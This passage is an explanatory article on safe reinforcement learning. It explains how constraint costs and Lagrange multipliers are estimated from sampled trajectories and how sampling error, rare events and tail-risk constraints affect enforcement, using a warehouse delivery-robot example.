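# Estimating constraint costs and Lagrange multipliers from sampled data in safe reinforcement learning

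## What safe reinforcement learning has to estimate

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the system to keep some measure of harm, such as collisions or wear on a machine, within a limit. The designer can state this limit directly, and the training procedure then has to find the penalty that enforces it. The main reason not to build a fixed penalty into the reward instead, given by Ray, Achiam and Amodei in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), is that nobody can work out before training which penalty corresponds to which level of safety. The system learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing at all if it is too severe.

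To do that, the procedure has to estimate how much harm the current behaviour causes on average, using only a finite sample of that behaviour.

### The constrained problem

A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state of the environment. One run of the policy produces a trajectory, or episode: a sequence of states and actions, with a reward r and a cost c at every step. The rewards along one trajectory add up to its reward return, and the costs add up to its cost return. Both totals are random, because the policy picks its actions by chance and the environment may respond by chance as well. Their expected values, the averages over every trajectory that the policy could produce, are fixed numbers:

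J_R(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t)]

J_C(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t)]

E stands for the expected value, s_t and a_t for the state and action at step t, and γ for a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later steps. J_C is the constraint value. Ray and colleagues left out the discount and assigned a cost of 1 to each step with an unsafe interaction, so in their experiments J_C is the average number of unsafe steps in an episode.

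A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts these pieces together. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next, a reward function, and one or more cost functions, each with a budget d. With a single cost, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The difference d − J_C is the slack, which is positive when the policy's cost J_C is below the budget d. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) trace the constrained MDP framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. When the environment is small and its transition probabilities are known, linear programming solves the problem exactly, without sampling. For a robot with cameras and continuous motor commands, the environment is large and the probabilities are unknown, so the learner has to run the policy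 and estimate J_C from the resulting data.

The constraint limits an average over episodes. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that an expected cost return treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. For example, a policy that costs 25 in every episode has the same J_C as a policy that costs 100 in one episode out of four and 0 in the other three. A CMDP can use other constraints, such as a limit on the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold, but a limit on expected cost is the usual one.

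### Cost at a price

Most practical methods handle the constraint through the Lagrangian, a single expression that combines the reward with the excess cost:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is a nonnegative number. L encodes the constraint through the lowest value it can take for a fixed policy as λ varies. If the policy exceeds the budget, raising λ lowers L without limit. If the policy keeps to the budget, L is lowest at λ = 0 (or at any λ when the slack is exactly zero), where it equals J_R. Maximizing this lowest value over policies therefore rules out every violating policy and ranks the others by reward, which is the original problem. When strong duality holds, the order can be swapped, so one can find the best policy for each λ and then choose the λ that minimizes the resulting value of L.

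The swap is useful because the problem has no constraint once λ is fixed. The term λd does not depend on the policy, so the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with reward r − λc, which any standard algorithm can work on.

This also makes λ a price on cost, so at λ = 0.5 each unit of cost cancels half a unit of reward. The best value, λ*, is what economists call the shadow price, the rate at which the best attainable reward would rise if the budget d were a little larger. λ* is therefore zero when the constraint does not bind. If the policy with the highest reward already has a cost below d, a larger budget would not increase the reward, and a positive λ would make the policy give up reward to reduce a cost that was already within the budget. Queen Mary University of London's lecture notes, *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality*, give this rule as complementary slackness: when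 a constraint does not hold with equality, its multiplier is zero.

Nobody knows λ* at the start of training, so the algorithm has to search for it. Let π_λ be the best policy at price λ. The slope of L(π_λ, λ) as λ changes is d − J_C(π_λ), and since the aim is now to make L as small as possible, each step goes against the slope:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η is the step size, and the maximum with zero keeps the multiplier from becoming negative. The multiplier rises when the policy's cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it. The derivation requires finding the best policy for the current multiplier before each multiplier update. Practical algorithms instead alternate between small updates to the policy and small updates to the multiplier, which is called the primal-dual update.

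This is standard practice, though Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) note in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that there is little empirical evidence on its robustness. The choice of η and of the initial multiplier matters. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, warns that large values may leave the agent with low reward and small ones may let it violate the constraint.

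The update as written uses the exact J_C, and no training run has that number. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a paper on safe learning for teams of agents, accordingly calls the exact version an idealised template. A real training run uses the average over a batch of N trajectories. If G_i is the cost return of trajectory i, then

Ĵ_C = (G_1 + G_2 + … + G_N) / N

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_C − d))

with the hat marking an estimate. That is the plain primal-dual update. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) gives the same average, taken over the episodes completed in one round of training, as the signal behind the multiplier in PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used method that adds the multiplier to PPO, a standard algorithm for training policies.

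### Which actions caused the cost

A batch average measures the policy's cost but does not show which actions caused it. To link cost to actions, most algorithms train a cost critic, a function that predicts future cost. The critic may be V_C(s), which predicts the cost still to come from state s if the agent follows the policy, or Q_C(s, a), which predicts that cost if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. In deep reinforcement learning, the critic is a neural network fitted to sampled trajectories, so it can predict costs for states that the batch barely covers, but those predictions may be consistently too high or too low.

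The difference between the two predictions is the cost advantage:

A_C(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s)

A positive cost advantage, A_C, means that an action brings more cost than the policy's average action in that state. The reward advantage, A_R, is defined in the same way, and the multiplier λ combines the two into one score, A_R − λA_C. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a drone that serves a mobile network, with λ = 4. Moving to a busy spot at high power has a reward advantage of 5.2 and a cost advantage of 1.4, so it scores 5.2 − 5.6 = −0.4. Hovering with a moderate allocation has a reward advantage of 2.8 and a cost advantage of 0.2, so it scores 2.8 − 0.8 = 2.0. If λ were zero, moving would score higher than hovering.

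The policy gradient turns these scores into a change of behaviour. A neural-network policy has a vector of parameters θ, and the gradient of J_C is the direction in θ along which expected cost rises fastest. A standard result expresses it as an average over trajectories:

∇J_C(θ) = E[Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) · A_C(s_t, a_t)]

The factor ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the direction that makes the action taken more likely, and the advantage sets the size and sign of that action's contribution. The formula is for undiscounted returns. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) gives the full direction of improvement as ∇J_R − λ∇J_C, where the multiplier λ sets the balance between increasing reward and reducing cost. The algorithm cannot compute the expectation exactly, so it averages over the batch and uses the critic's predictions in place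 of the true advantages.

### Sampled quantities and their errors

Three sampled quantities, then, carry the constraint into training:

- the constraint value J_C, estimated by the batch average;
- its gradient ∇J_C, estimated from the same trajectories with the help of the critic;
- the multiplier λ, which accumulates past estimates of J_C.

The multiplier may look out of place on this list, since the algorithm sets λ itself and can read it off to the last digit. But as long as the price stays above zero, repeated updates amount to

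λ_k = λ_0 + η Σ_{j<k} (Ĵ_C,j − d)

where Ĵ_C,j is the average of batch j. The current price is a running total of everything the batches have reported, their errors included. (Stooke and colleagues put it in the language of control engineering: the update is an integral controller acting on the constraint.)

The expected squared error of an estimate Ĵ_C is its variance plus the square of its bias. The bias, E[Ĵ_C] − J_C, is the gap between the estimate's average over many repeated samples and the true value. The variance, E[(Ĵ_C − E[Ĵ_C])²], is the spread of the estimate around its own average. For complete, independent episodes from the current policy, the batch average has no bias, and a larger batch reduces its variance. A cost critic usually has both bias and variance, and more data will not remove bias that comes from what the network cannot represent or from how the algorithm trains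 it.

Two other problems look similar during training but have different causes. Stooke and colleagues point out that overshoot and oscillation are inherent in the dynamics of Lagrangian training, because λ reacts to violations with a delay, so λ and the constraint cost can oscillate even if every measurement is exact. The other problem is stale data. Trajectories from an earlier policy may give an excellent estimate of that policy's J_C, but the λ update needs the current policy's J_C.

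A policy violates the constraint if its true J_C exceeds d, regardless of the estimate from a sampled batch. It is over-conservative if its true cost is further below the budget than the constraint requires and it gives up reward as a result. Over-conservatism is harder to detect than a violation. Over the 18 constrained tasks in Ray and colleagues' benchmark, PPO-Lagrangian finished with an average normalised return of 0.24, on a scale where unconstrained PPO scores 1, and a normalised violation of 0.026 on the same kind of scale. Meeting the budget requires giving up some of that reward, but we cannot tell from the scores alone how much of the lost reward a better-informed algorithm could have kept.

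### A delivery robot

In a simple example, a robot carries parcels across a warehouse, and each trip is one episode. The robot hits something with probability p, in which case the trip has a cost of 100; otherwise the cost is 0. The constraint value is then J_C = 100p, and with a budget of d = 25, the robot satisfies the constraint exactly when p is at most 0.25. Training uses batches of N = 30 trips.

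The budget and batch size come from Ray and colleagues, who set a cost limit of 25 and, for their two simpler robots, collected 30,000 steps per batch, or 30 episodes of 1,000 steps. To keep the arithmetic short, the delivery robot incurs all its cost at once, whereas their robots incur it in small amounts over many steps.

Suppose that the price stands at λ = 0.5, the step size is η = 0.01, and the robot hits something on 9 of its 30 trips. Then

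Ĵ_C = 9 × 100 / 30 = 30

λ ← max(0, 0.5 + 0.01 × (30 − 25)) = 0.55

Raising the Lagrange multiplier from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the penalty for a collision with a cost of 100 from 50 to 55 units of reward, which can be enough to change behaviour. Suppose a shortcut adds 10.5 units of reward to a trip and raises the chance of a collision by 0.2, which adds 20 to the expected cost. The penalty for that added cost is 10 units of reward under the old multiplier and 11 under the new one, so the shortcut is no longer worth taking after the increase.

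With 6 collisions instead of 9, the average would have been 20 and the multiplier would have dropped to 0.45. If the multiplier had started at 0.03, the same 6 collisions would have lowered it to −0.02, and the floor would have raised it to zero.

Software libraries often replace the plain step with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients, and this can change the size of the step considerably. The *Lagrangian Methods* page in the SafePO library's documentation gives an example with a starting multiplier of 0.001, a learning rate of 0.035 and a measured cost of 50 against a limit of 25. The plain rule would raise the multiplier to 0.001 + 0.035 × 25 = 0.876 in one step. Adam's first step is about as large as the learning rate, however large the violation, so it would raise the multiplier to only about 0.036.

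Seven collisions in a batch of 30 trips give an average of 23.3 and eight give 26.7, so no batch can average exactly 25. As a result, whenever the robot's Lagrange multiplier is above zero, every batch will change it, even if p = 0.25 and the robot is exactly on budget.

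## Sampling error in the average cost

The spread of cost returns across trajectories and the number of trajectories in the batch determine how far the batch average usually falls from the true cost.

### The standard error

Let σ² be the variance of a single cost return, E[(G − J_C)²]. If the N trajectories are independent runs of the same policy, their variances add:

Var(Ĵ_C) = Var(G_1 + … + G_N) / N² = Nσ² / N² = σ² / N

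The square root of this, σ/√N, is the standard error of the batch average, the typical distance between the average and the true cost. Halving the standard error takes four times as many trajectories.

A trip by the delivery robot has a cost of 100 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so σ = 100√(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.2, the true average cost is 20 and σ is 40, so the standard error for a batch of 30 trips is 40/√30, or about 7.3. The typical error is therefore larger than the slack of 5 that the algorithm needs to measure.

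N is the number of trajectories, not steps. Steps within an episode depend on each other (a robot wedged against a shelf at step 400 is probably still there at step 401), so 30,000 steps may give only 30 independent samples of the cost return. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017) used batches of 50,000 steps both for a point robot with 15-step episodes and for a simulated humanoid with 1,000-step episodes, which gives about 3,300 episodes per batch for the point robot and 50 for the humanoid.

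### Where the spread comes from

The spread σ builds up along the trajectory. Let G_t be the cost still to come from step t, so that G_t = c_t + γG_{t+1}. The law of total variance splits the variance of a random quantity into the part that some other variable explains and the part that remains once that variable is known. Applying it first to the action and then to the next state s′ gives

Var(G_t | s_t) = Var_a[Q_C(s_t, a)] + E_a[Var_{s′}(c_t + γV_C(s′))] + γ² E[Var(G_{t+1} | s_{t+1})]

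The term with Q_C is the spread that the policy adds by choosing at random between actions with different expected costs. The term with V_C is the spread that the environment adds by responding at random. What remains is the same variance one step later, so the equation has the recursive form of a Bellman equation, the standard relation between the value of a state and the value of the state after it. Sobel derived equations of this kind in 1982 for discounted returns over an infinite horizon, and *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) extends them to episodes that end. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) gives the version above, with separate action and environment terms, and unrolls it into a sum: the variance of the whole return is the expected total of the single-step variances, with weight γ^{2t} on step t. (If the starting state is itself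 random, the variance of V_C over starting states comes on top.)

Suppose the delivery robot takes its shortcut on half its trips, and the chance of a collision is 0.3 with the shortcut and 0.1 without it. The overall collision probability p is then 0.2. The expected cost is 30 with the shortcut and 10 without it, each 10 away from the average of 20, so the choice of route contributes a variance of 100. Whether a collision happens on the chosen route contributes 2,100 with the shortcut and 900 without it, or 1,500 on average. The total variance is 1,600, which is 40² as before, and only a sixteenth of it comes from the robot's random choice of route.

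The variance a step adds to an episode's total cost depends on how much the step changes the forecast of that total, which may have little to do with the cost incurred at the step. Consider a robot that spends an average of 25 steps in a hazard during a 1,000-step episode, at a cost of 1 per step, so the constraint value is 25. If each step is unsafe with probability 0.025, independently of the others, every step adds about 0.024 to the variance. The total variance is 24.4, σ is 4.9, and a batch of 30 episodes has a standard error of 0.9. If the robot instead gets stuck in the hazard for 100 steps in one episode out of four, the constraint value is still 25, but the variance is 1,875 and the standard error is 7.9. All of this variance arises when the robot either gets stuck or gets past the hazard. The costly steps that follow add none, because the total is already certain. If the robot gets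 stuck for the entire episode one time in forty, the constraint value is again 25 and the standard error is 28.5.

Longer episodes are noisier because each extra step can add variance and never reduces it. The noise grows at a rate that depends on how strongly the steps are linked. If they are independent, σ grows with the square root of the episode length H while the expected cost grows with H, so the error grows in absolute terms but shrinks relative to the cost. If they are linked, σ can grow faster, but only up to a limit. Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the single-step variances add up to at most the order of H² when the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Bounding each step separately would give H³, because the forecast can change by as much as H at any one of the H steps. It cannot change that much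 at every step, because the single-step variances add up to the variance of a return that never exceeds H. The same reasoning applies to costs, and HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, define a single-step variance for each constraint as they do for the reward. In the worst case, then, the standard error grows in proportion to H.

### False alarms and missed violations

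A batch average can be above the budget when the true cost is within it (a false alarm), or within the budget when the true cost is above it (a missed violation). With a budget of 25 and 30 trips, the delivery robot's average exceeds the budget when at least 8 trips end in a collision. The binomial distribution gives the exact probability of this.

| Collision probability p | True cost | Standard error | Chance that the average exceeds 25 |
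|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 5.5 | 0.8% |
| 0.20 | 20 | 7.3 | 23.9% |
| 0.25 | 25 | 7.9 | 48.6% |
| 0.30 | 30 | 8.4 | 71.9% |
| 0.40 | 40 | 8.9 | 95.6% |

A robot with a true cost of 20 therefore appears to exceed the budget in about 24% of batches, even though it is within it. A robot with a true cost of 30 exceeds the budget by a fifth but appears to be within it in about 28% of batches.

In about one batch out of twelve, the robot with a true cost of 30 has exactly six collisions. At the earlier step size, this lowers λ by 0.05, although an exact measurement would have raised it by the same amount. False alarms raise λ when it should fall, which tends to make the policy too conservative. Comparing the average with a stricter threshold, as safety margins do, would reduce missed violations but increase false alarms.

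For batches that are not too small, a normal approximation gives the probability of landing on the wrong side of the budget:

P(wrong side) ≈ Φ(−|d − J_C|√N / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It gives 25% and 27% for the robots with true costs of 20 and 30, close to the exact figures. The only thing that matters in this formula is the distance from the budget, counted in standard errors. Four times as many trips cut the false alarms at a true cost of 20 from 24% to about 7%. At a true cost of 24, the same batch of 120 trips still gives a false alarm about 35% of the time.

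### Policies on the budget

This dependence on distance is the basis of an argument that sampling noise does more harm to constraints than to rewards:

1. Learning from rewards requires only a ranking of actions, but enforcing a constraint requires the level of the cost.
2. When the constraint binds, the best policy has a true cost equal to the budget.
3. For a policy on the budget, an estimate with roughly symmetric errors falls on the wrong side about half the time, however large the batch is.

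If all of this is right, successful training moves the policy toward the place where samples are least able to separate safe from unsafe.

A constant error of 5 in every predicted reward leaves the reward advantages unchanged, because subtracting V from Q cancels it. A constant error in the cost returns cancels from the cost advantages in the same way, and the policy update needs only those advantages once λ is fixed. But the level of the cost matters, because it is used to set λ. If every cost return comes out 5 too low, a robot with a true cost of 30 appears to be exactly on budget. Ranking actions correctly by reward is not enough either, because the score A_R − λA_C depends on the sizes of the advantages as well as their order.

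The level of a cost is also not necessarily harder to estimate than the level of a reward. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues studied small environments in which the learner draws n samples from every combination of state and action, builds a model from them and plans with it. Their bound on the error is √(32|S|H³/n) for both the reward and each cost, where |S| is the number of states and H is the number of steps. The number of samples needed to bring the reward within ε of the best and every cost within ε of its budget grows only logarithmically with the number of constraints. In an environment with 100 states, 4 actions and 100 steps, and with a 5% chance of failure, their formula gives about 2% more samples with one constraint than with none.

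The usual shortcut for describing the best policy fails in a CMDP, so their estimates have to be accurate for every policy at once. As a result, their sample requirement grows with |S|², whereas the best unconstrained bounds grow with |S|. They know of no lower bound for CMDPs, so the extra factor of |S| may come more from the method of proof than from the problem. Their guarantee also allows each cost to exceed its budget by ε. Ruling out any violation is a stricter requirement that takes more samples, as a later section discusses.

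The best policy's cost should equal the budget, because if some slack remains and a costlier policy earns more, mixing in a little of the costlier one raises the reward. Suppose one policy earns 50 at a cost of 20 and another earns 60 at a cost of 40. With a budget of 25, a robot that picks the second policy on a quarter of its trips earns 52.5 at a cost of exactly 25. The argument needs a policy class that allows such mixtures, and a neural network of fixed size may only approximate them. It also needs a constraint that binds. When the constraint doesn't bind, false alarms can be rare. If the policy with the highest reward has a collision probability of 0.1, for example, a batch of 30 trips gives a false alarm less than 1% of the time, and larger batches do so less often. The constraints did bind in the experiments of Achiam and colleagues, who also trained an unconstrained algorithm and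 found that the behavior that maximized reward violated the constraint.

The figure of one half is nearly right for the delivery robot, where p = 0.25 gives 48.6% at N = 30. A larger batch makes the errors smaller but no less frequent. Skewed costs change the figure. If a collision costs 2,500 and happens on one trip in a hundred, the true cost is still 25, but 74% of batches contain no collision and have an average cost of zero. The other 26% have an average of at least 83. When costs are this rare, the symmetry returns only once batches are large enough to contain many collisions.

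This pattern does not hold when the budget is zero. Costs are never negative, so a policy that meets the budget has zero cost in every episode. σ is then zero and false alarms cannot happen, although missed violations still can. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) studies zero budgets and points out that the multiplier can then only increase.

The harm from an estimate that falls on the wrong side of the limit depends on how the algorithm uses it. A robot with a true cost of 25.1 is measured as safe about half the time, but it exceeds the limit by only 0.1. The plain primal-dual update changes λ in proportion to the measured excess, so for a policy whose true cost is exactly at the limit, the errors average out to zero (as long as λ stays above its floor). Methods that use only the sign of the excess don't weight errors by size. CRPO, one of the algorithms that Wagner and colleagues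 review, reduces cost when the current estimate is over the limit and raises reward otherwise. Near the limit, sampling noise largely determines which of the two it does.

The argument is therefore strong when a policy must be judged strictly safe or unsafe, but considerably weaker when the cost only has to stay within a small tolerance. It also assumes that the errors are symmetric, which slightly favors the algorithm, because optimization tends to select policies whose sampled cost happens to be too low.

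### What the guarantee of CPO covers

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues introduced, comes with a limit on how large a violation one update can cause. CPO does not carry a multiplier from one update to the next. Each update solves a new constrained problem: among the policies close to the current policy π_k, find the one with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost stays within the budget. "Close" means that the average KL divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities of two policies differ, is at most δ. The predicted cost of a candidate policy is

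J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

In this expectation the actions come from the candidate but the states come from the current policy, which is the only policy with data. The candidate would visit somewhat different states, so the prediction is slightly wrong. Achiam and colleagues prove that an update that solves this problem satisfies

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the expected cost advantage of the new policy's actions relative to the old policy. The added term accounts for the difference between the states the two policies visit, and it shrinks with δ.

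With realistic settings the term is very large. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, which makes the factor multiplying ε about 5,600. If a step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of an episode cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 200. With a budget of 10, the bound exceeds 200 once ε exceeds 0.034, and it then no longer excludes any possible cost. The numerical value of the guarantee therefore explains little of CPO's good results in practice.

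The proof also takes J_C(π_k) and the cost advantages as known. The algorithm estimates both from a batch, and a batch that underestimates the current cost permits a higher true cost after the update. Carrying the errors through the inequality gives

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + [J_C(π_k) − Ĵ_C(π_k)] + (error in the advantage term) + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

For the delivery robot at p = 0.25, the quantity in square brackets has a standard error of 7.9. A smaller δ does not reduce this error, which remains even if the policy hardly changes. CPO checks each proposed update and shortens the step if the predicted cost is too high, but the check uses estimates from the same batch, so it does not catch an error in that batch.

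In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) extend CPO to limits on the probability of a high cost. They acknowledge that their bounds, like those of the original CPO paper, leave out any error from estimating advantages or expected cost returns from sampled trajectories. Achiam and colleagues name sampling error among the reasons for adding a safety factor, and in most of their experiments they constrained a raised cost that included the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon. With this addition the true cost stayed closer to its limit, although CPO nearly satisfied the constraint without it.

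Their results give some indication of where sampling error mattered. CPO held the cost almost exactly at the limit in the two environments with the point robot, where each batch contained roughly 800 to 3,300 episodes. Batches for the more complex robots contained between 50 and 200. The standard error predicts this pattern, but the point robot is also by far the easiest to control, and the experiments do not separate the two explanations.

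A detail in the appendix is more telling. For the complex robots, Achiam and colleagues had to reduce the weight of distant costs when they estimated cost advantages. Without this, the algorithm greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient and took unsafe steps. Sampling noise alone can produce such an overestimate. If a gradient estimate b̂ is correct on average, its squared length is still too large on average:

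E‖b̂‖² = ‖b‖² + (sum of the variances of its components)

Under CPO's linear approximation, a policy that is over budget then appears to need only a small correction, so its true cost stays too high. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it.

### What benchmark papers attribute to finite samples

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) report in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* that CPO and similar methods enforce constraints badly when their estimates of trajectory cost are far from the truth. These methods need the estimates because they turn a limit on whole trajectories into limits on single decisions. Jiang and colleagues instead add the exact cost accumulated so far to the state and reduce the reward once that cost passes the limit. They do not distinguish noise from bias in the estimates, however, and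 more data would reduce only the noise.

Wagner and colleagues suggest that sparse costs and finite-sample noise in the gradients partly explain why safe reinforcement learning methods still violate constraints. They compared their method, SB-TRPO, with ten others on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to the benchmark of Ray and colleagues, with the cost limit set to zero. Each policy update used 20,000 steps, which is 20 episodes if an episode lasts 1,000 steps. On a task where a point robot must reach goals among hazards, the safest method completed 88% of episodes without any cost and CPO completed 86%, but both had negative average reward. SB-TRPO earned positive reward but completed only 68% of episodes safely. Even methods that put feasibility first fell short on the harder tasks, which led Wagner and colleagues to suspect causes common to all the methods.

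That is an inference from a shared failure, and the paper has no experiment that varies only the batch size. With the same 20,000 steps per update, SB-TRPO completed about 99% of episodes safely on an easier driving task and all of them on a task with a hopping robot, so the number of samples cannot be the whole explanation.

Wagner and colleagues ran SB-TRPO with advantages computed directly from sampled returns, and again with generalized advantage estimation, which uses a learned critic to reduce variance but introduces some bias. The version with sampled returns was safer and earned less reward. When they raised the share of the achievable cost reduction that each update must deliver from 0.75 to 0.8 for the version with the critic, the two versions reached similar safety and reward. This is indirect evidence that gradient noise is not the main obstacle. If it were, the version with the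 critic should have done better, unless the critic's bias offset the benefit of lower variance.

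## Rare and extreme costs

At a collision probability of 0.2, almost every batch of 30 delivery trips contains a few collisions, and the batch average is wrong because the batch has slightly too many or too few. The harms that people most want to prevent are usually much rarer. Many batches then contain none, so their average cost is zero whether or not the policy is safe.

### Counting rare events

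Let p be the probability that an episode contains some harmful event, and let p̂ be the share of the N episodes in a batch that contain it. The variance of p̂ is p(1 − p)/N. This gets smaller as the event gets rarer, but p² gets smaller faster, so the relative variance grows:

Var(p̂) / p² = (1 − p) / (pN)

Suppose p is estimated as the fraction of N independent episodes in which an event occurs. The typical error, as a fraction of p, is √((1 − p)/(pN)). For a rare event this is close to 1/√(pN), where pN is the average number of events in a batch. At p = 0.2 and N = 30, pN is 6 and the typical error is 37% of p. At p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, pN is 1 and the typical error is about as large as p itself. Reducing that error to a tenth of p would take about 100,000 episodes.

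If every event has the same cost, the batch average has the same relative variance. Suppose a collision costs 25,000 and happens on one trip in a thousand, so the true cost again equals the budget of 25. The chance that a batch of 1,000 trips contains no collision is 0.999^1000, or 37%. If the robot became twice as likely to collide, its true cost would be twice the budget, but 14% of batches would still have an average cost of zero.

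The cost gradient has the same problem. Without a critic, the estimate weights each trajectory's actions by the trajectory's cost, so a batch with no event gives a gradient of zero. Liu and Feng (2022) describe the general difficulty in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. They note that at the safety level of human drivers, one fatality occurs about every 100 million miles on average. They also prove that if only a share ρ of the data contributes to the true gradient, and the rest adds noise of the same average size, an estimate from all the data has at least 1/ρ times the variance of an estimate from only the informative part.

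This filtering does not improve a cost gradient computed from raw cost returns, because episodes without the event already contribute exactly zero. The relative variance is still of order 1/(pN). Filtering is also difficult in practice because, as Liu and Feng point out, the learner needs near misses as well as crashes to find out which actions prevent a crash. A later section covers a different remedy, importance sampling, which makes rare events more frequent in the data and then corrects for the change.

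Learning from the safe episodes instead does not avoid the problem. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) requires a whole trajectory to stay within a safe set with probability at least 1 − δ. Its basic gradient estimate is nonzero only if every step of the trajectory is safe, so it provides no safety signal early in training if nearly every trajectory contains a violation. When violations are rare, nearly every trajectory contributes, but the contributions almost cancel because ∇log π averages to zero over all trajectories. The relative variance then grows like 1/p², which is worse than the 1/p from counting violations. Chen and colleagues reduce the noise with a critic that predicts the probability of staying safe for the rest of the episode, so that the safe steps before a violation also contribute.

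### When a batch contains no event

A batch with no events still limits how large p can plausibly be. If the N episodes are independent, the probability of seeing no event is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper confidence limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3/N

The approximation uses ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is accurate for small p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and drug researchers use it for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends the general formula, which allows other confidence levels. At 99%, the limit is about 4.6/N.

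For the robot whose collisions cost 25,000, the collision probability could still be as high as 0.003 after a batch of 1,000 trips without a collision. The true cost would then be 75, three times the budget, even though the measured cost is zero. After only 30 trips without a collision, the probability could be as high as 0.095.

Showing that an event has a probability below 2% therefore takes about 150 episodes, all without the event. The episodes also have to come from one fixed policy, so event-free batches from successive policies in training do not add up to one large sample. (Methods that compare costs within small groups of samples have a related problem when a group contains no violation.)

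### Four limits on the tail

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) examines how bad the worst episodes are under a limit on expected cost, using five standard safe reinforcement learning algorithms on three navigation tasks. With a budget of 25, the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost between 110 and 455. On one task, CPO's mean cost of 19 was within the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

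Limiting the tail directly requires a cost limit ℓ for a single episode and a small probability ε, the share of episodes that the constraint treats as the tail. (This ε is different from the one in the guarantee for CPO.) As before, G is the cost return of an episode and σ is the standard deviation of G. The literature uses four related constraints.

**Probability of exceeding the limit.** The constraint P(G > ℓ) ≤ ε fits into an ordinary CMDP if an episode has a cost of 1 when G exceeds ℓ and 0 otherwise. The expected value of this indicator cost is the violation probability p.

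The **value-at-risk** (VaR_ε) is the lowest level that the cost return exceeds with probability at most ε. Requiring VaR_ε ≤ ℓ allows exactly the same policies as the probability constraint, but VaR_ε is a cost level, while p is a probability.

**Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR).** CVaR_ε is the average cost of the worst share ε of episodes, so it also depends on how severe those episodes are. A standard formula, with (x)⁺ for the larger of x and zero, is

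CVaR_ε = min_η { η + E[(G − η)⁺] / ε }

VaR_ε is a value of η that attains the minimum. CVaR_ε is the average cost of the worst episodes, and VaR_ε is the cost level where those episodes begin. The average is at least as high as that level, so CVaR_ε ≤ ℓ implies VaR_ε ≤ ℓ.

**Cantelli's bound.** This constraint uses only the mean and the variance. For any distance a > 0 above the mean and any u ≥ 0, Markov's inequality applied to (G − J_C + u)² gives

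P(G − J_C ≥ a) ≤ (σ² + u²) / (a + u)²

The right-hand side is smallest at u = σ²/a, where it equals σ²/(σ² + a²). Setting a = ℓ − J_C and requiring the result to be at most ε gives

(1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (ℓ − J_C)²

provided that J_C is below ℓ. At ε = 0.02 the factor 1/ε − 1 is 49, so the mean must lie at least seven standard deviations below the limit.

An example shows how the constraints differ. Suppose a trip normally costs 20, but one trip in a hundred costs much more. The limit is ℓ = 100 and ε = 0.02.

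| Cost of the rare trip | P(G > 100) | VaR | CVaR | J_C + 7σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1% | 20 | 70 | 90.6 |
| 150 | 1% | 20 | 85 | 111.8 |
| 200 | 1% | 20 | 110 | 147.2 |

All three policies satisfy the probability constraint, and would still satisfy it if the rare trip had a cost of a million. The policy in the last row violates the CVaR constraint, and only the policy in the first row satisfies the Cantelli constraint. This order of strictness holds in general. Any policy that satisfies the Cantelli constraint also satisfies the CVaR constraint, because Cantelli's bound has to hold for every distribution with the given mean and variance.

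An ordinary constraint on expected cost can also enforce a probability limit, but it is often stricter than necessary. Chen and colleagues describe the usual substitute, which limits the expected share of unsafe steps so that the expected number per episode is at most δ. The probability that an episode contains any unsafe step is then also at most δ. But if unsafe episodes typically contain 100 unsafe steps each, this constraint allows only a fraction δ/100 of episodes to be unsafe.

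### How many episodes carry information

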